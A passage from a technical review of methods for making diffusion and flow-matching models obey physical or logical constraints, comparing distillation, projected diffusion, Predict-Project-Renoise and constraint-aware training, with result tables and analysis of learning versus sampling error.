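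Averaging valid solutions cannot be the main reason for distillation's advantage, because its lead was largest on the Poisson and Helmholtz equations. Both equations are linear in the fields that the model generates, so an average of valid solutions is also valid, and the penalty does not conflict with the squared error. The paper's appendix gives another explanation, based on a simplified linear model. As described earlier for physical fields, a denoiser learns very slowly to remove violations at low noise. The student avoids this problem because it only has to suppress the part of its final output that violates the constraint.

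The first row also probably understates how much a penalty on averages can help. Bastek and colleagues reported a reduction of about two orders of magnitude on Darcy flow, whereas the rerun reduced the squared residual by only 22%. The rerun used a different kind of network and different permeability maps, and it trained for 10,000 steps instead of 300,000. It also seems to have used the same penalty weight at every noise level. Three of the rerun's four quality figures for Burgers' equation have the same digits as those for the Poisson equation, so at least one set probably contains a copying error.

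Distillation had little effect on other measures of quality. On Darcy flow, the student's samples were slightly closer to the data than the teacher's by one measure of the overall distribution. The error in the spread of values at each pixel rose from 0.069 to 0.082 after distillation, but refinement reduced it to 0.002.

The result does not show where the teacher's violations came from. The student copies finished samples, so it inherits the effects of both a poor score and coarse steps, and the penalty reduces both. The team states this explicitly in its analysis of a simplified model, where the penalty divides the student's violation by 1 + λ, whatever its source, but never reduces it to zero.

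### Projecting noisy states

In 2024, Christopher and colleagues introduced projected diffusion models, which enforce constraints during sampling without retraining. At each noise level, the sampler repeats a step several times:

x ← P(x + γ·score(x, t) + √(2γ)·fresh noise).

Here γ is the step size and P moves its input to the nearest allowed point. The last operation is a projection, so the finished sample satisfies the constraint if the projection succeeds.

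In tests of the method, generated human figures never sank into the floor or floated above it, and FID rose only slightly, from 0.63 for an ordinary conditional model to 0.71. On two maps with obstacles, all of the method's paths avoided collisions, compared with 77% and 53% for the ordinary model. Path lengths were similar.

Several tests of constraint enforcement impose rules that the training data do not obey. Some add obstacles that were absent during training. Another uses a model trained on videos of objects falling under Earth's gravity and enforces the Moon's gravity instead. The samples followed the Moon's law exactly, although no training example did. The network cannot have learned this law, which came entirely from the projection used to enforce it.

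Projecting noisy states onto a constraint that the data already obey can make an error-free model produce the wrong distribution. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the constraint is that samples stay in this range. At t = 1, noise has moved 63% of the states outside the range, as expected even for an exact model. Projection moves half of these to 0 and the other half to 1. If an exact ODE sampler continues from there, the states at 0 all end at 0.316 and those at 1 all end at 0.684. Every sample is valid, but none lies below 0.316 or above 0.684. Without projection, every sample would also have been valid, and the samples would have been spread evenly between 0 and 1.

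Projected diffusion adds fresh noise at every step, so it would not create such sharp spikes. But Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that projecting noisy samples makes the samples diverge from the learned distribution. Their theory has a related weakness because it describes sampling as a search for the most likely allowed point, and a sampler that always found that point would produce the same sample every time.

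### Predict, project, renoise

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe argue that a noisy state should not satisfy the constraint, because the constraint applies to clean data. Projecting the clean estimate instead can change a few values without adjusting their surroundings, which leaves jumps in a field that should be smooth. It can also favour common outcomes. In the earlier example with values of +1 and −1, projecting an exact denoiser's estimates would again reduce the share of −1 from 10% to 1.8%.

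Their algorithm, Predict-Project-Renoise, works as follows at each noise level:

1. **Predict.** Take an ordinary sampling step to reach the noisy state x.
2. **Project.** Adjust x with a standard optimiser until the clean estimate D(x, t) satisfies the constraint as closely as possible.
3. **Renoise.** Take this estimate and add fresh noise of level t.
4. **Repeat.** Go back to the projection a fixed number of times before moving to the next level.

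Adjusting x instead of the estimate lets the network change the surroundings too. The fresh noise returns the state to the noise level that the network was trained to handle at that step.

The justification comes from an ideal version of the algorithm. Given a noisy state, it would draw a random clean sample from those that are plausible given that state and allowed by the constraint, then add noise. Repeating this leads to the correct distribution of noisy states for the constrained data, whatever the starting point. Nobody can draw such samples directly, so the practical algorithm uses the denoiser's estimate instead, which is again an average.

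Repeating the renoising step more times does not remove the resulting bias. For example, if the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the constraint has no effect, repeating the step indefinitely at low noise leaves a variance of about ½, as with Tweedie reprojection in the Sudoku experiments. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe acknowledge a bias that repetition cannot remove and say it is small when nearly all the probability lies near one allowed sample.

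The experiments compared seven methods on points in a plane and on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The tests on points used 24 combinations of a data distribution and a constraint. The mixing score is the share of nearest-neighbour links that join a generated point to a reference point, and it should be 0.5 if the two distributions match. For the equation, the last column gives the typical distance from the true solution.

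| Method | Points: valid | Points: mixing score | Equation: valid | Equation: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Project-Renoise | 79.0% | 0.375 | 82.7% | 0.503 |
| HDC | 30.3% | 0.375 | 0.0% | 1.152 |
| CPS | 31.6% | 0.373 | 0.0% | 1.179 |
| Projected diffusion | 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.8% | 1.137 |
| Trust sampling | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0.0% | 0.614 |
| DPS | 1.0% | 0.279 | 0.0% | 1.089 |
| MMPS | 3.6% | 0.340 | 1.0% | 0.830 |

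The new method produced by far the most valid samples, but on the points its mixing score only tied with HDC's, which projects the clean estimate and then renoises. Producing more valid samples therefore does not necessarily make the distribution more accurate. The validity rates also depend on a very strict tolerance. Each constraint on the points requires some function f to be zero, and a sample passes only if f is within about 0.002 of zero, so some of the samples that fail may violate the constraint only slightly.

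The low scores for projected diffusion are weaker evidence against projecting noisy states than they appear. The paper describes the method in one place as projecting noisy states and in another as projecting clean estimates, so it is unclear which one the comparison tested.

The 82.7% refers to a constraint added at sampling time, which required the sine of the field to match a known solution at three of 128 moments. It does not measure how often the samples obey the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

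Without the algorithm's renoising step, sampling diverged on the equation. Projecting the clean estimate directly produced no samples that met the condition and left sharp jumps in the fields. On a measure of such jumps that should equal 1, the full method scored 1.80, so its repair still left some excess jumps. Trust sampling scored 2.01, and CPS, projected diffusion and HDC scored 4.4 to 4.5.

### Training a network for projection

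*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) argues that projection harms sample quality because the network never encounters it in training. Its sampler predicts a finished sample, projects it, moves part of the way back towards the starting noise, and repeats. The new training loss includes the projection:

||P(z + v(x_t, t)) − x_0||²,

where z is the starting noise, v is the predicted velocity, and z + v is the predicted clean sample. The ordinary loss is the same without P. When the projection needs an iterative solver, training traces the error back through a fixed number of the solver's iterations.

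Ordinary training already penalises violations of a linear constraint, as explained for the turbulence models. The new loss does not, because the projection corrects them. The network's own predictions could therefore become less valid even as the projected samples improve.

Both losses give the ideal velocity the same component along the allowed set, so any gain for a linear constraint must come from helping an imperfect network learn that component better. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on physical fields, local weather and material microstructures, which would fit this explanation. But training still uses states on the straight path between noise and data rather than the states that the projected sampler visits, so some exposure bias remains.

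### Which comparisons separate learning error from sampling error?

When the score is known exactly, any remaining violation comes from the sampler or the repair. The distillation work includes such a test, on data close to the line x1 = x2, where the two coordinates typically differ by 0.0009. Guidance based on the clean estimate produced differences of up to about 0.01. An unguided sampler with the exact score should do better, so the guidance probably caused most of these violations.

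A second method, ECI, projected each clean estimate onto the line. It satisfied the constraint exactly but distorted how the samples were spread along the line. The projection is unlikely to have caused the distortion in this case, because exact estimates already lie almost on the line. Another part of the sampler is more likely the cause.

In experiments on Darcy flow that changed one aspect of the teacher at a time, students had lower residuals when their teachers took more sampling steps, which points to some sampling error. Training the teacher for 6,000 steps instead of 2,000 lowered the student's squared residual by 31%, but extending training to 10,000 steps lowered it by only another 2%. Sampling error and insufficient training therefore both seem to have contributed, although the student's penalty makes it hard to say how much of the teacher's own residual came from each.

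Another test used D-Flow, which keeps the network and the sampler unchanged and optimises only the starting noise. It reduced the squared residual on Darcy flow to 34% of the ordinary model's. The violation therefore depends on where sampling starts, so it cannot be a constant bias like the one in the x1 + x2 = 1 example. The result does not show whether the network or the sampler's steps caused the error when sampling started from ordinary noise.

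Methods that learn from finished samples have the same limitation. The labels in Naderiparizi and colleagues' classifier guidance record only whether a sample failed, so the classifier learns to offset errors from both learning and sampling. Training on rollouts also mixes the two sources of error, because the network adapts to the particular steps its sampler takes. An equivariant architecture is more specific because it rules out one kind of learning error regardless of the sampler.

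For linear constraints, projection could be used to measure learning error. An exact denoiser's clean estimate satisfies a linear constraint for any input, even if the sampler has made large errors. The distance that projection moves the estimate therefore directly measures learning error at that noise level, and researchers could record it before each correction. For nonlinear constraints, this test works only at low noise, where the possible clean samples lie close together and their average is nearly valid.
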